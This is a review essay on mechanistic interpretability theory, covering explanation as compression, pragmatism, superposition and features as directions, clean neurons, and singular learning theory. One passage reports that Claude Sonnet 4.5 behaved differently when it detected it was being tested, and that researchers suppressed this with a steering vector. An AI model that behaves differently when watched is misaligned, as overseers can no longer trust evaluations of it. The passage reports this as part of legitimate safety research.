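An explanation must do more than match the intermediate values, because a printout of all the weights would reproduce them perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation also compresses. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. They add that not every compression helps, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what people can understand as well as on what is in the network.

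Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has only one ur-explanation. Barez and colleagues treat this as an open question and give an example of why it is hard to settle. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, which generalise adding hours on a clock. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account covering both. Each of the earlier explanations fitted the evidence well enough to be published, so a good fit doesn't show that researchers have found the network's own explanation, though a realist could reasonably say that they were closing in on the truth.

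The explanatory view mostly covers claims about one model. It defines faithfulness for a particular model and distribution of inputs, so a perfect explanation of Pythia-160M on English text would imply nothing about Llama. Researchers would have to compare explanations of many models, or show why training produces similar models, to get a general principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't assume any particular way of representing features, so their view could be right even if linear representation and superposition were both false.

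They do make one general conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. But the conjecture is hard to refute, because researchers who fail to understand a network can always say that they need better tools or more time. In practice it works as a heuristic that gives researchers a reason to keep looking for explanations.

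### Pragmatism

Pragmatists value dictionaries, probes and steering vectors for what people can do with them, so they don't need a network to have a unique set of features, or even a unique explanation. Smith's review comes close to this view, describing sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration and approximation but not for finding a model's true variables.

Researchers who rely on the general claims have often been cautious about them. Templeton and colleagues, who trained the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, called superposition useful but said it "still isn't that tested". Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, and they say superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

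Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have adopted more pragmatic priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose eight authors include Smith. It describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team can work on directly and measure progress on. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

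These decisions are only weak evidence about the general claims, because a team that fully accepted the superposition hypothesis could have made the same choice. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which counts somewhat against the more ambitious forms of realism. But much of the case for the change rests on urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

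The best argument for pragmatism is that partial understanding has been enough for some jobs. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of testing. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector and observed how the model then behaved. They didn't have to explain how the model recognised a test, or show that the vector was one of the model's natural units.

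However, interpreting such a result takes some theory. If the model behaves worse with the vector added, the vector may have stopped it from detecting the test or made it less careful in general. To tell these apart, researchers have to know what the vector represents. Barez and colleagues warn that steering vectors can stop working on new kinds of input without any sign of failure. They also summarise Leo Gao's case for ambitious interpretability. Gao argues that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in future systems.

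Calling linear representation an approximation also leaves open where it fails, and a good approximation comes with an account of its errors. Physicists often replace sin θ with θ when they analyse a pendulum. They know this is 0.5 per cent too high at 10 degrees and 21 per cent too high at 60 degrees, so they can tell when to stop using it. Nobody can yet say in advance which features of a language model will be close to linear, or at which layers, so for now "useful approximation" mostly describes past successes.

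### From neurons to directions to curves

We can use Lakatos's idea of a research programme to take the general claims seriously without treating them as finished theory. This means asking whether each revision predicted anything new.

The first major revision redefined features as directions in activation space rather than individual neurons, because some neurons responded to unrelated things. By Lakatos's standard this revision was progressive, because it led to successful new predictions instead of only explaining away those neurons. One prediction was that small networks trained on sparse features would store more features than they have dimensions, and they do. Another was that dictionaries would find features that no single neuron shows, and they found some of InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. A third was that a trained language model would contain useless or harmful connections,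 and a small transformer did.

Allowing features to have several dimensions was also progressive, though less clearly so. It implied that moving an activation around the circle of weekdays would change the model's answers to questions about dates, and it did. A bolder extension, that the circle also represents the time of day, failed when Gupta and colleagues tested it in Llama.

The latest revision allows features to be curves and surfaces of any shape. It has produced one result that the older picture would not have suggested, a curve that Bhalla and colleagues found for measurement error in scientific text. But each revision permits more shapes than the last, and a claim that permits every shape doesn't predict which ones will be found. Smith compares these revisions to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to keep planetary orbits circular.

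A research programme also needs a core that stays fixed. Here, the core could plausibly be the claim that activations are sums of parts that later layers can use separately. Circular and curved representations are compatible with this claim, but onion codes are only partly compatible, because the network can't read their parts separately. "Features are neurons" and "features are directions" can't be the core, because researchers gave up the first and have had to qualify the second.

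Cammarata, one of the first researchers to move from neurons to directions, has recently criticized that move. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) re-examines the InceptionV1 circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from this combination of neurons, so nothing was hidden there.

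Cammarata blames the unreadable late layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed responses to neurons that gradually extend to related things. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, roughly 90 per cent of cases had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related ones. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

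The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. The original version of superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons, especially if they rarely occur together, while Cammarata expects neurons to cover broader concepts. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car and large ones had neurons for particular cars. This favours Cammarata's account for these models, but it is weaker evidence against later versions of superposition, because Prieto and colleagues showed that related features can also share dimensions.

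Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A convincing label is also weak evidence that the network uses a neuron as the label suggests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes some supporting evidence from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the model relies mainly on a small share of its neurons for any one token, but a neuron that is rarely active can still have several unrelated meanings.

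Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than a typical MLP layer has neurons. If most of those neurons represent different things, the layer writes more features to the stream than the stream has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Clean neurons would then give researchers an independent count of a language model's features, which the superposition hypothesis has always lacked.

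### Theory from training dynamics

Some researchers expect a theory to come from studying how networks learn. Barez and colleagues describe a programme called developmental interpretability, whose central claim is that the training process can explain properties that are hard to understand in a finished network. Past work on the general claims gives this some support. The residual stream's special axes turned out to come from the Adam optimiser, and the smeared-key experiment tested induction heads by changing when they could form.

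The programme's main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which studies models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Around a solution, there is a region of weights where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so the coefficient λ is 1. If the loss is x², so that y makes no difference, the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. Dividing ε by four divides the disc's area by four but only halves the strip's. The second model has the lower coefficient because the loss constrains only one of its weights, so it is in effect simpler. The coefficient can therefore distinguish two models with the same number of weights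 and the same minimum loss.

Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates of this coefficient in transformers change around when recognisable structures form. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training, and have not yet used the coefficient to forecast a transition. A curve with several bends will often have one near any event of interest, so a match found afterwards is a much weaker test than a forecast.

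Other work on training has made forecasts, mostly of behaviour. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This prediction is useful, but it doesn't cover which features or circuits will produce the ability.

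A theory of training would have to predict those internal structures from the data, the architecture and the optimiser to replace the general claims. Work on induction heads has come closest. The mechanism explains why the heads need text that repeats reliably, but researchers still had to fit the formula for when the heads form.
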